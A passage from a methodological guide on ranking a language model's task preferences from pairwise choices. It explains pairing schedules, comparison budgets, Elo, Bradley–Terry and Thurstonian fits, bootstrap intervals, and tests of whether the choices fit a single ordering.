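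*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on sets of 136 to 168 outcomes, with a median of about 9,100 queries for each model and set. A set of 136 outcomes has 9,180 pairs, so adaptive selection at this size takes about as many queries as asking about every pair once. The study held back 5% of the pairs for testing, which is worth copying. Saving more members of a species nearly always scored higher than saving fewer, as expected. This shows the procedure can recover an obvious order, though it is an easy test.

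### What a partial schedule can miss

After round 2 in the example, the poem and the meal plan both have two wins, but no chain of comparisons connects them. The poem, debugging, the blood test and alphabetising have only been compared with each other, and so have the other four tasks. Adding 500 points to every rating in one group would not change any prediction within either group, so the data cannot place the two groups on one scale. Round 3 connects the groups by pairing tasks across them.

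Comparing each task with three or more random opponents is almost always enough to connect a large pool. The pool will split into separate groups, though, if the experimenter compares coding tasks only with coding tasks and writing tasks only with writing tasks. Software can check for a split by starting from any task, following comparisons from task to task, and seeing whether it reaches all of them.

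Even if comparisons link every task in the pool, directly or indirectly, the results can fail to give a usable scale. If a task such as writing a poem has never lost, raising its score always makes a Bradley–Terry model fit the results better, so no finite score fits best. The same problem arises if every harmless task beats every harmful request it meets. The results are then evidence of a large gap between the two groups but put no upper limit on it. Finite scores require each part of the pool to have at least one win over the other, however the experimenter divides the pool in two. Some fitting methods always return finite scores by pulling extreme ones towards the middle, but the size of the gap then depends heavily on the method.

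An early upset affects which pairs are compared next. Because the invented language lost in round 1, it was compared with temperature conversion in round 2, which revealed little about a task that belongs at the top. It will probably rise again in later rounds, but if the final ranking only counts wins, it will stay one win behind. *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks language models by the jokes they write, uses temporary scores to choose the pairs and then calculates the final ratings separately from all the results. With this method, an early upset still wastes some comparisons but has less effect on the ranking.

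Starting with several random rounds may also help. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos found that an even split between random and Swiss rounds worked best on average among the splits they tried, but at about 550 comparisons it did worse than Swiss rounds alone. A few random rounds still seem worthwhile in a large pool, mainly because they link its tasks through comparisons.

Pairing tasks by score can also make a ranking look more certain than it is. Education researchers noticed this when they had examiners compare pairs of essays instead of marking them. Barber's *Five go marking an exam question* reports that adaptive pairing typically takes 9 to 12 rounds, and that its supporters claimed reliabilities (the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise) above 0.93, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for ordinary marking. Tom Bramley ran simulations and concluded that the adaptive pairing had inflated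 those figures. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute and the fix that the software's developers then designed. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that Swiss tournaments can exaggerate scores too, and that the usual statistical corrections don't fully fix this.

Swiss pairing can spread out the scores even when a model has no preferences. If the model chose by tossing a coin, some tasks would win their first few comparisons by luck, and Swiss rounds would then pair them with other lucky tasks. Any further win would count as a victory over a strong opponent, which would push the scores further apart. An experimenter can measure this effect by running the planned schedule on simulated coin tosses before paying for any queries. If the real scores are spread no more widely than the simulated ones, the ranking provides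 little evidence of preferences.

The largest gap in the data is in comparisons between tasks ranked far apart. Under Swiss rounds, a task near the top seldom meets one from the middle after the first few rounds. If the model preferred poems to debugging, debugging to data entry, and data entry to poems, the schedule might never pair data entry with poems, and the experimenter needs all three comparisons to find the cycle. If Anthropic's 90,000 comparisons had used random pairs, they would have included all three comparisons for about 21,000 of the 7.8 billion possible sets of three tasks. Swiss rounds would do this for more sets, but mostly among tasks with similar scores.

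It therefore makes sense to reserve perhaps 5% to 10% of the budget for random pairs, and to run a complete round robin on a small sample of tasks from the whole range of scores. Comparing every pair of 40 tasks in both orders takes 1,560 queries, under 2% of a 90,000-query budget, and covers all three pairs in each of 9,880 sets of three tasks.

### How many comparisons to collect

An experimenter with about 90,000 queries could spend them in very different ways:

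| Schedule | Tasks | Opponents per task | Answers per pair | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss rounds, one order | 3,600 | 50 | 1 | 90,000 |
| Swiss rounds, both orders | 1,800 | 50 | 2 | 90,000 |
| Round robin, both orders | 300 | 299 | 2 | 89,700 |
| Round robin, five answers per order | 134 | 133 | 10 | 89,110 |

Comparing more tasks allows more precise claims about kinds of task. Suppose the measured correlation between difficulty and score is 0.3. With 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 0.18, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to fairly strong. With 3,600 tasks, the margin is about 0.03. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, and an experimenter would learn much less from 3,600 variations on 20 templates.

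Comparing each task with more opponents makes its score more precise. If a task has m evenly matched comparisons, the standard error of its score is at least 347/√m Elo points. That is about 49 points for 50 comparisons, and about 90 for the roughly 15 per task that Gilg and colleagues used with Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. For the difference between two tasks with 50 comparisons each, the 95% margin is about 136 points, so a 100-point gap, at which the higher-scoring task wins 64% of the time, could easily be due to chance. A ranking of 3,600 tasks from 50 rounds can separate the top from the middle, but it can't reliably order the 400th and 500th tasks if their scores are close.

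Repeating a comparison improves the estimate for that pair only. When the model's answers split evenly between two tasks, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points after ten answers and about 10 after a hundred. For a ranking, comparing a task with a new opponent is usually more useful than repeating a pair, because it also averages out anything peculiar about one pairing. At a temperature near zero, an exact repeat adds almost no information.

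Repeats are worthwhile for testing whether a change in the prompt alters particular choices. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models rank countries differently when writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. They used only 15 countries, which form 105 pairs, and asked about each pair 20 times in each order. With six questions and five contexts, this required 126,000 prompts per model, more than Anthropic's whole tournament. About 80% of the answers agreed across the two orders. Using only those answers, the researchers found a significant effect of context in 37% of their 300 tests. One answer per pair would have missed many of these effects.

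The simplest way to check whether a tournament has enough comparisons is to run it twice and see whether the rankings match. Kinnear, Jones and Davies describe two widely used measures of reliability in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. Scale separation reliability is calculated from a single set of fitted scores, and adaptive pairing can inflate it. Split-halves reliability compares the scores from two halves of the data, but in a Swiss or adaptive tournament the early answers determine the later pairs, so two halves of one run are not independent. Running the whole schedule twice from different random first rounds avoids this problem. If the two rankings agree on the top and bottom tasks but differ in the middle, the middle tasks need more opponents. Further rounds for the whole pool would waste queries on tasks whose places are already clear.

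## Computing a ranking from the choices

Suppose a pool has four tasks, A, B, C and D, and a model chooses between each pair ten times. Each row of the table shows how many times the model chose one task over each of the others.

| Task | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Total wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 7 | 9 | 20 | 67% |
| B | 6 | – | 8 | 9 | 23 | 77% |
| C | 3 | 2 | – | 8 | 13 | 43% |
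| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 13% |

The win totals put the tasks in the order B, A, C, D. More elaborate methods usually give the same order for data this complete. They differ in the distances they put between the tasks and in how well they work when some pairs are never compared.

### Counting wins

Copeland counting gives a task one point for each opponent it beats more often than not. B scores 3, A scores 2, C scores 1 and D scores 0. The method needs no statistical model, but it treats B's 6–4 win over A the same as its 9–1 win over D. If A had won two more of its ten comparisons with B, A would have come first.

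Copeland scores are also harder to get exactly right in a large pool. Li calculates the chance that the best item gets the full score it should when a model compares every pair once in each order. If the model departs from its usual choice 10% of the time, that chance is 53% with four items and 2% with 20. The order can still be right when a score is slightly wrong, so the ranking is less affected than the scores.

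Win rates preserve the margins of victory that Copeland counting discards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends calculating their margin of error with the Wilson interval, which stays accurate for rates near 0% or 100%. The interval is 59% to 88% for B and 49% to 81% for A, so 30 comparisons each aren't enough to show which the model prefers.

Win rates are fair only if every task faces the same opponents. In Swiss rounds, tasks mostly meet others of similar popularity, so the win rates of both popular and unpopular tasks drift towards 50%.

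### Elo ratings

Elo takes the opponent into account. Every task starts with the same rating, usually 1500, and each comparison changes the ratings of the two tasks involved. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the standard formulas. If a task has rating R and its opponent has rating Q, its expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

and its new rating is

R + K(S − E)

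where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one result can move a rating, and 32 is a common choice.

Suppose A and B both start at 1500 and B wins. The expected result was 0.5, so B gains 16 points and A loses 16. B is now rated 32 points higher, so A's expected result in their next comparison is 0.45. If A wins, it gains about 17.5 points and finishes on 1501.5, with B on 1498.5. Each task has won once, but the later winner is about 3 points ahead.

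Over more comparisons, the order of the results can reverse a ranking. In the example, B beats A six times out of ten. B finishes 90 points ahead if A's four wins come first, but A finishes 6 points ahead if B's six wins come first.

Elo gives recent results more weight. With K = 32 and evenly matched opponents, the influence of a result on a task's rating halves after about 15 further comparisons. This weighting suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a model's preferences should not change between rounds if it sees each pair in a fresh conversation. In a tournament, Elo is mainly useful for keeping running scores to choose the next pairs.

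When ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, the usual remedy is to shuffle the recorded comparisons, recalculate the ratings from the start, and average the results over many shuffles. This needs no new queries. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons between two language models and found that the average ratings stabilized after about 100 shuffles. Ratings from a single order were reliable when one model won at least 60% of the time, but not when the two were nearly equal.

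*HumorRank* averages ratings over ten shuffles of 10,800 comparisons. A model's final rating had a standard deviation of about 30 points across shuffles. Averaging ten shuffles would reduce that to about 9 points, and 100 would reduce it to about 3. Ten seems too few, since the calculation takes almost no compute.

Shuffling removes the effect of order, but the ratings still depend on K. Averaged over every possible order of the ten comparisons between A and B, the Elo gap is a little over 40 points, while a 60% win rate corresponds to 70, because ten comparisons are too few to move the ratings far enough from 1500. In one simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, the first model narrowly beat the second and the second easily beat a third. With K = 1, the average over 100 shuffles put the second model 20 points above the first. With K = 16, the first came out 7 points ahead. A published Elo ranking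 is hard to assess without K, the number of comparisons per task and the number of shuffles.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model uses all the comparisons at once, so their order makes no difference. It gives each task a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that the model chooses B over A is

P(B over A) = b / (a + b)

A task three times as strong as another should win three out of four comparisons between them. The score s is the natural logarithm of the strength, so the first task's score minus the second's is the log-odds of choosing the first over the second. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, credits the model to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, long before Bradley and Terry.

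The likelihood of a set of strengths is the probability that they would produce the recorded choices. For the example it is a product with one factor for each of the 60 choices:

(b/(a+b))⁶ (a/(a+b))⁴ × (a/(a+c))⁷ (c/(a+c))³ × (a/(a+d))⁹ (d/(a+d))¹ × (b/(b+c))⁸ (c/(b+c))² × (b/(b+d))⁹ (d/(b+d))¹ × (c/(c+d))⁸ (d/(c+d))²

The best-fitting strengths are those that make this product as large as possible. No formula gives them directly, but Zermelo found a simple update that approaches them step by step. For B, which won 23 comparisons and met each opponent ten times, it is

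new b = 23 / (10/(b+a) + 10/(b+c) + 10/(b+d))

The other tasks have the same formula with their own win totals. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Set every strength to 1.
2. Calculate a new strength for each task. In the first pass every denominator is 15, so the new strengths are 20/15 for A, 23/15 for B, 13/15 for C and 4/15 for D.
3. Divide all four by their geometric mean, which keeps the numbers from drifting and changes no prediction.
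4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strengths stop changing.

To put the scores on the familiar scale, the Center for AI Safety dashboard converts them with the formula 1500 + 400s/ln 10, which is about 1500 + 174s. The example then develops like this:

| Task | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Final rating | Final strength | Final score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1500 | 1607 | 1642 | 1657 | 1681 | 2.83 | 1.04 |
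| A | 1500 | 1583 | 1604 | 1610 | 1613 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| C | 1500 | 1508 | 1494 | 1480 | 1463 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| D | 1500 | 1303 | 1261 | 1252 | 1243 | 0.23 | −1.48 |

After about a dozen passes, every rating is within a point of its final value. The fitted strengths predict that the model will choose B over A 60% of the time, which matches the data. Some predictions are slightly off because four strengths can't reproduce six separate results exactly. The predicted rate is 78% for B over C, compared with 80% in the data, and 93% for B over D, compared with 90%.

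Zermelo's update can be slow in a large pool. Newman rearranged it into a simple update that reaches the same answer sooner. On 247,531 comparisons of 9,097 photographs, Newman's version took 22 passes, compared with 911 for Zermelo's. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) also suggests that Newman's version is more efficient. Most experimenters will fit the Bradley–Terry model with a statistics package, because it is a form of logistic regression.

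When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry order always matches the order of the win totals. The model is more useful when the schedule is incomplete. Suppose the experimenter in the example had never compared A with B or B with D. B would have won 8 of its 10 comparisons, all against C, and A would have won 16 of its 20 against C and D. Both would have a win rate of 80%, but some of A's wins came against D, the weakest task. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for this and puts B about 95 points ahead.

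To correct for position bias, Wang and colleagues add a constant to the difference between the two scores and fit it along with them.

The basic model doesn't allow ties, so if the language model picks a different task in each of the two orders, each task gets one win. Mazeika and colleagues justify this by arguing that a model that always answers "A", or always answers "B", is using the letter to express indifference when the question doesn't let it say so. For experiments that let the model declare a tie, Newman describes an extension with one more parameter, which sets how often evenly matched items tie.

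### The Thurstonian model

In a Thurstonian model, each task's utility has a mean μ and a variance σ². Each comparison draws one utility per task from normal distributions, and the language model chooses the task with the higher draw. The probability is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

If every task has the same variance, the Thurstonian model is almost the Bradley–Terry model with a different curve. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the estimates as nearly identical, and the main reason to prefer Bradley–Terry is that its formula is easier to compute. The curves differ noticeably only at the extremes. At four times the gap where both models predict a 75% win rate, the weaker task wins one comparison in 82 under Bradley–Terry and one in 287 under the Thurstonian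 model. Few tournaments collect enough comparisons between such distant tasks to tell which is right.

Giving each task its own variance makes a bigger difference. A vaguely worded task might win 40% of its comparisons with the most popular task and 60% with the least popular, while the most popular beats the least popular 95% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry strengths fits these results. The most popular task beats the vague one at odds of 1.5 to one, and the vague one beats the least popular at the same odds, so under Bradley–Terry the most popular should beat the least popular at 2.25 to one. The observed odds are 19 to one. A Thurstonian model can fit all three results by placing the vague task midway between the other two, with a standard deviation about 4.5 times theirs.

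This flexibility requires more data. In the four-task example, a Thurstonian model with separate variances has six free parameters, as many as there are pairs. It could match almost any results, so a good fit would not be evidence that the model is right. Autenrieth had more data, with each of his 144 scenarios appearing in 1,430 comparisons. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that Thurstone's original version also allowed the impressions of different items to be correlated. With a correlation for every pair, the unknowns outnumber the pairs.

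For a task tournament with 50 comparisons per task, Bradley–Terry seems the better default. An experimenter who suspects that choices involving some tasks are unusually erratic can fit both models and check which better predicts held-out comparisons.

### Tasks that never lose

A task that never loses has no finite Bradley–Terry score. Suppose B won all its comparisons, including all ten against A. If B's rating is 400 points above A's, the probability of ten straight wins is 39%. At 800 points it is 91%, and at 1,200 it is 99%. The probability keeps rising as the gap widens, so software that maximises the likelihood will either fail or stop at some arbitrary large number.

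A prior fixes this by treating extreme strengths as unlikely before any data arrive. Newman's version gives each task two imaginary comparisons with a task of average strength, one win and one loss, so no task has a perfect record. If B met only average tasks and won all ten comparisons, its odds of beating an average task would be 11 to 1, which puts it 417 points above average. After 50 straight wins, it would be 683 points above.

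Those ratings reflect the number of comparisons as much as the model's preference, so it is better to report that the task never lost than to quote its exact rating. The prior also moves every other score toward the average. In the original example, two imaginary comparisons per task shrink the gap between B and D from 438 points to about 400. Wang and colleagues similarly keep scores finite by penalizing their squares.

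### Fixing the zero

The zero point is arbitrary, so the scale needs a reference point. The choice doesn't affect the order, and conventions vary. Newman sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes fixing one model's score at zero. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), the public leaderboard holds a model called Mixtral at 1,114. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which compares AI systems on remote-work projects, sets its human baseline to 1,000.

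In a task tournament, the opt-out option can serve as the reference point. Suppose C in the example was "Do nothing". Subtracting its rating from all four puts B at +218, A at +150, C at 0 and D at −220. The model would choose B over doing nothing about 78% of the time, and D only about 22%.

Fixing the opt-out option's score at zero hides its margin of error, which moves into the scores of the other tasks. A shared zero also doesn't make two models' scores comparable, because the models might interpret "Do nothing" differently.

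### Margins of error and tied ranks

A bootstrap estimates how much the scores might have changed if the experimenter had collected the data again:

1. Draw 60 comparisons at random from the 60 recorded, allowing the same one to come up more than once.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to the 60 that came up.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. For each task, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores.

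*SciArena* (2025), where people compare models' answers to questions about scientific literature, uses 100 repetitions. With so few, each end of a 95% range depends on two or three extreme values. Fitting the model takes little enough compute that more repetitions are practical.

Some resamples will contain no wins for an unpopular task. D won only four times in the example, and about 1.6% of resamples would miss all four. The experimenter therefore needs a prior for the bootstrap even if the original data didn't require one.

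The width of the intervals depends on what is resampled. *Remote Labor Index* resamples whole projects, because several comparisons can concern the same project. If a task tournament uses ten wordings of the question, resampling single answers shows how the ranking might change if the tournament were rerun with the same ten wordings. Resampling the wordings as well comes closer to showing how it might change with new ones.

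Chiang and colleagues tried both a bootstrap and a formula based on standard errors, and chose the formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. The intervals below come from the ordinary standard-error formula. A bootstrap should give roughly similar ones.

| Task | Rating | Approximate 95% interval | Rank if overlaps count as ties | Possible ranks from the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
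| B | 1681 | 1561–1801 | 1 | 1–2 |
| A | 1613 | 1501–1725 | 1 | 1–3 |
| C | 1463 | 1355–1572 | 1 | 2–3 |
| D | 1243 | 1102–1384 | 3 | 4 |

The fourth column uses Chiang and colleagues' rule, in which a task's rank is one plus the number of tasks whose entire interval lies above its own. A, B and C share first place because the bottom of B's interval is just below the top of C's.

This rule is cautious because two intervals can overlap even when the data clearly separate the tasks. One score is unlikely to be much too high while the other is much too low. A more sensitive method calculates the gap between two tasks in every resample and checks whether the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero. By the standard-error formula, B leads C by 218 points with a margin of 185, so B ranks above C. B leads A by only 68 points with a margin of 176, so ten comparisons per pair are too few to tell which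 of the two the model prefers. A 68-point lead would exceed its margin only with about 67 comparisons per pair.

A task can tie in this way with two others that don't tie with each other. Here A ties with both B and C, but B ranks above C. The last column therefore lists every rank that the tested gaps allow for each task. For A, these are first, second and third.

Testing many gaps between scores will produce some false separations. Chiang and colleagues widen their intervals so that all of them should hold at once. A tournament with thousands of tasks needs a similar correction before anyone claims that one task ranks above another. Averages over groups of tasks are usually more precise. Wang and colleagues fit a score for each of 180 professional tasks, then average the scores by industry and carry the uncertainty in the scores through to the averages.

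### Do the methods agree?

The choice of method matters least when the schedule is balanced. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ranking Unraveled* on two sets of human votes about language models' answers. The first set, from Chatbot Arena, was very uneven, with 244,978 comparisons of 57 models and between 954 and 30,416 per model. The second, from an evaluation tool called SLAM, had 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

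One study compared Elo and Bradley–Terry with Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko extends Elo with a measure of how uncertain each rating is. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models, usually towards the winner of a comparison, and the models are ranked by how many walkers end up at each.

Daynauth and colleagues looked for sets of three models in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third, and counted how often each method ranked the three in that order. They then fitted each method to 75% of the data and scored its predictions for the remaining 25% on a scale from 0 to 1.

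| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced SLAM data, the methods predicted almost equally well, and the rank correlation between any two was at least 0.89. Bradley–Terry was best at preserving the order of models, but only by a small margin. The percentages are consistent with a test on about 120 sets of three models, which would mean it ordered five more sets correctly than Elo. On the uneven Arena data, some rank correlations were only 0.74 to 0.81. Elo predicted best there, while Bradley–Terry overestimated models that won most of their comparisons.

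Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo despite its good predictions, because its results depended heavily on K and some ranks remained unstable after more than 1,000 shuffles. They recommend Bradley–Terry for small or balanced data sets and Glicko for large, uneven ones. The instability they found conflicts with the finding that about 100 shuffles are enough, but that finding came from simulations of two models whose win rate was fixed in advance. The order of 11 real models is probably harder to settle when some are nearly tied.

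These results come from people's votes on models and may not hold for task tournaments. Many voters with different tastes produced the Arena data, while a single model makes all the choices in a task tournament. A tournament may also have thousands of tasks with about 50 comparisons each, far fewer than any model had in either data set. But a round robin or a fixed number of Swiss rounds gives every task the same number of comparisons, which avoids the unevenness that caused most of the disagreement. Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings also agreed closely in a smaller data set. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes by clinicians on 12 models, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95.

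### What the scores mean

The order of the tasks is the most reliable part of the result, at least for tasks whose ranks don't overlap. The distances between tasks depend on more assumptions. If the experimenter uses a fitted model, the order doesn't depend on K or on the choice of zero, and in a balanced tournament simple win counts can confirm it.

A rating gap measures how consistently the model chooses one task over another, not how strongly it prefers that task. B's lead over D is more than six times its lead over A, but the preference may not be six times as strong. For example, a model might choose to sort 20 words instead of 21 in 99 out of 100 comparisons, simply because the list is shorter. Those two tasks on their own would then come out about 800 points apart, even though they differ by only one word.

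Gaps also depend on settings unrelated to the tasks, such as temperature. Suppose a model answers with a single letter, without reasoning first, and chooses B over A 70% of the time at temperature 1.0, which gives a gap of 147 points. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, so the model chooses B 84% of the time and the gap doubles to 294 points, though the order of the tasks stays the same.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average utilities correlated above 0.99 across temperatures, as did GPT-4o mini's. The utilities could still be stretched in this way, because a correlation stays the same when every gap grows in proportion.

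If one model's ratings run from 1100 to 1900 and another's run from 1400 to 1600 on the same tasks, the first model chooses more consistently. It may have stronger preferences, or it may just vary less from one answer to the next.

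## Testing whether the choices fit a single ordering

Every ranking method returns scores, even when the choices have no order. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. Each task wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. The scores therefore don't distinguish this model, which has a clear preference in each pair, from one that chooses at random.

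More data doesn't fix this. With 1,000 answers per pair, the three scores would still be equal and their margins of error would be tiny, so a narrow margin doesn't show that one score per task is a sensible summary.

### What a ranking assumes

A ranking with meaningful distances between the tasks needs four things to be true:

1. A single ordering lies behind all the model's choices.
2. The choices are stochastically transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.
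3. Each result depends only on the two tasks on offer. Earlier comparisons and the rest of the pool make no difference.
4. How often one task beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

Stochastic transitivity has a weak and a strong form. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. The weak form requires A to beat C at least half the time too. The strong form requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

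| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 30% | fails | fails |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | holds | fails |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | holds | holds |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | holds | holds |

An ordinal ranking needs only the weak form of transitivity. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C just 60% of the time. The order A, B, C is still right, but the distances between them make no sense, because A would have to be closer to C than to B even though C is below B. The strong form rules that out, but it isn't enough for Bradley–Terry scores. Under Bradley–Terry, two steps at odds of nine to one multiply to 81 to one, so A should beat C about 99% of the time. If the real figure is 90%, the scores are wrong even though the choices pass both transitivity tests.

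### Counting circular triads

A circular triad is a set of three tasks in which the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of them circular, so random choices would produce a circular triad a quarter of the time.

A model with a clear order also produces some circular triads. For the imaginary Model X in the first section, with its shares of 55%, 95% and 96%, about 4% of triads would be circular if each pair were asked once, only because its answers vary. The observed count should therefore be compared with the count in artificial choices generated from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. Only an excess over the simulated count is evidence against a single ordering.

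A low count can also mislead. Halving Model X's temperature would cut the rate from 4% to about 0.2% without making the model more coherent in any ordinary sense.

Blumer and colleagues measured how much of the data conflicts with a single ranking, which counting triads doesn't show. For numbers, names and fictional cities, they looked for the order that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. The contradicted choices are called a minimum feedback arc set. When they took the majority answer for each pair across 50 wordings of the question, the best order contradicted 7% of the majority results for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. Results for single wordings varied much more. The best order contradicted a third of the choices for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" but only 0.2% for "which one would you put first?"

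That 0.2% is almost perfect consistency, probably because the model was sorting the numbers by size. A tournament can pass every test of transitivity because the model has interpreted the question as something other than a request for its preference. Some of the inconsistency under the other wordings also comes from the order of presentation rather than from circular choices. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so a model that picks whichever item comes first contradicts itself on that pair, regardless of how it ranks the items.

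### Predicting pairs that the fit has not seen

Another test is to hide some pairs, fit the scores to the rest, and predict the hidden ones. If the experimenter hides the comparisons between A and C in the circular example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two pairs that A will beat C 84% of the time, but A actually wins 30% of the time.

The experimenter has to hold out all the answers for a pair. If half the A–C answers stay in the data used for fitting, the fit has already adjusted to them and the test is too easy.

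An accuracy figure is meaningful only in comparison with the highest accuracy any method could reach. If a model's answers to a typical pair split 70–30, no method can predict its individual answers more than about 70% of the time. An accuracy of 68% would be excellent for that model, but 80% would be poor for a model whose answers split 95–5. Researchers can estimate the maximum by repeating a few hundred pairs at least ten times each. Large tournaments seldom include these repeats, so their accuracy figures are hard to judge.

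### Testing the shape of the noise

Goodness-of-fit tests compare all the recorded shares with the fitted ones. The classic version squares the difference between each count and its predicted count, divides by the predicted count, and adds up the results. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the total should be close to the number of pairs minus the number of free scores.

For three tasks that is 3 − 2 = 1. With 100 answers per pair, the circular example gives a total of 48, which is very strong evidence of misfit. With ten answers per pair it gives 4.8. A total at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so ten answers per pair are barely enough to detect even a complete loop. The four-task example from the previous section gives about 0.15, where 3 would be typical, so it shows no misfit.

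Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, work out how small a misfit such a test can detect. Their generalized Thurstone model covers any rule of the form

P(A over B) = F(score of A − score of B)

where F is a fixed curve that rises from 0 to 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstonian model with equal variances. The test fits the best scores for a chosen F and measures the distance between the predicted shares and the real ones. When every pair is compared k times in a pool of n tasks, the smallest detectable distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk).

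This affects how to divide a fixed number of queries between tasks and repeats. About 90,000 queries can cover 300 tasks with two answers per pair or 134 tasks with ten. The product nk is 600 for the larger pool and 1,340 for the smaller one, so the smaller pool should be able to detect a misfit about a third smaller. A study that mainly tests whether the choices fit a scale should therefore use fewer tasks and more repeats, whereas more tasks and fewer repeats suit a broad ranking.

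Many task tournaments violate the theory's assumptions. Makur and Singh assume that the experimenter fixed the pairs in advance, but in a Swiss tournament the pairs depend on earlier results. They also assume that no task wins or loses almost every comparison, which fails when the pool includes harmful requests. They note that the test covers only the pairs in the data. A Swiss tournament that never compared a top task with a middle one can't show that such pairs fit the model.

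Simulation avoids the first two problems:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model and measure its misfit to the real choices.
2. Run the whole schedule again, but let a computer draw the answers from the fitted probabilities.
3. Refit the model to the simulated answers and measure the misfit again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. If the real misfit is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the Bradley–Terry model is probably wrong.

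If each pair has only one answer, it helps to group pairs with similar predictions. Among pairs where the ranking model gives one task an 80% chance of winning, that task should win about 80% of the time. This check can show that the curve converting score differences into win probabilities is wrong, but it can miss loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because their prediction errors can cancel out within a group.

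The pattern of the misfit often suggests its cause. If one task does better than predicted against strong opponents and worse against weak ones, its description may be vague. If no task wins more than about 95% of the time, even against opponents with much lower scores, the language model may be choosing at random in about a tenth of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model can account for this with one extra parameter for random choices.

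### Earlier comparisons and the rest of the pool

Comparisons can't influence each other if each takes place in a fresh conversation. But earlier text might influence a choice when an experimenter puts 20 pairs in one prompt to save money, or tests a model in the middle of a long job. Asking a few hundred pairs both in fresh conversations and after earlier text would show whether this matters. Mazeika and colleagues ran a similar test by placing their questions inside software-engineering logs. They tracked seven outcomes at ten points as the log grew longer, and the fitted utilities hardly changed. However, the logs were unrelated to the choices, and 19 earlier task choices might have more influence.

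If the scores form a true scale, removing some tasks and refitting will also leave the gaps between the others unchanged, within their margins of error. Suppose the poem leads debugging by 100 points in the full pool, but by only 20 after the harmful requests are removed. The 100-point gap then came mostly from how each task did against harmful requests, so it is weak evidence of how the model chooses between the poem and debugging.

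Running the tournament twice tests whether anything else changed between comparisons. Sampling noise alone lowers the correlation between two runs to about

S² / (S² + e²)

where S is the standard deviation of the true scores and e is the standard error of each measured score. With 50 comparisons per task, e is about 49 Elo points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 200, two runs should correlate at about 0.94, and if it is only 60, at about 0.60. A correlation well below the expected figure points to something other than sampling noise, such as an update to the model between the runs. But a high correlation doesn't show that the choices are transitive. The circular example would give the same three equal scores every time.

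### The case for coherence

Mazeika and colleagues claim that larger models' choices fit a single ordering better. They based this claim on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. A few were close to tasks, such as spending six hours helping an author edit a novel. The researchers normally asked each question ten times at temperature 1.0.

Researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. This probability fell steeply as models became more capable, and was below 1% for the largest. They also fitted a Thurstonian model to each language model's choices and used it to predict which outcome the language model would favour in held-out pairs. These predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Larger models also more often chose the same outcome when the order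 of the options changed. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes of spelling, phrasing and option labels.

Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, and the rate here was below 1%, so these models clearly had some order. It is less certain whether they could rank similar outcomes consistently. Three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will usually differ greatly in appeal, and almost any sensible model will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact. A pool of 500 ordinary writing and coding tasks would be a harder test.

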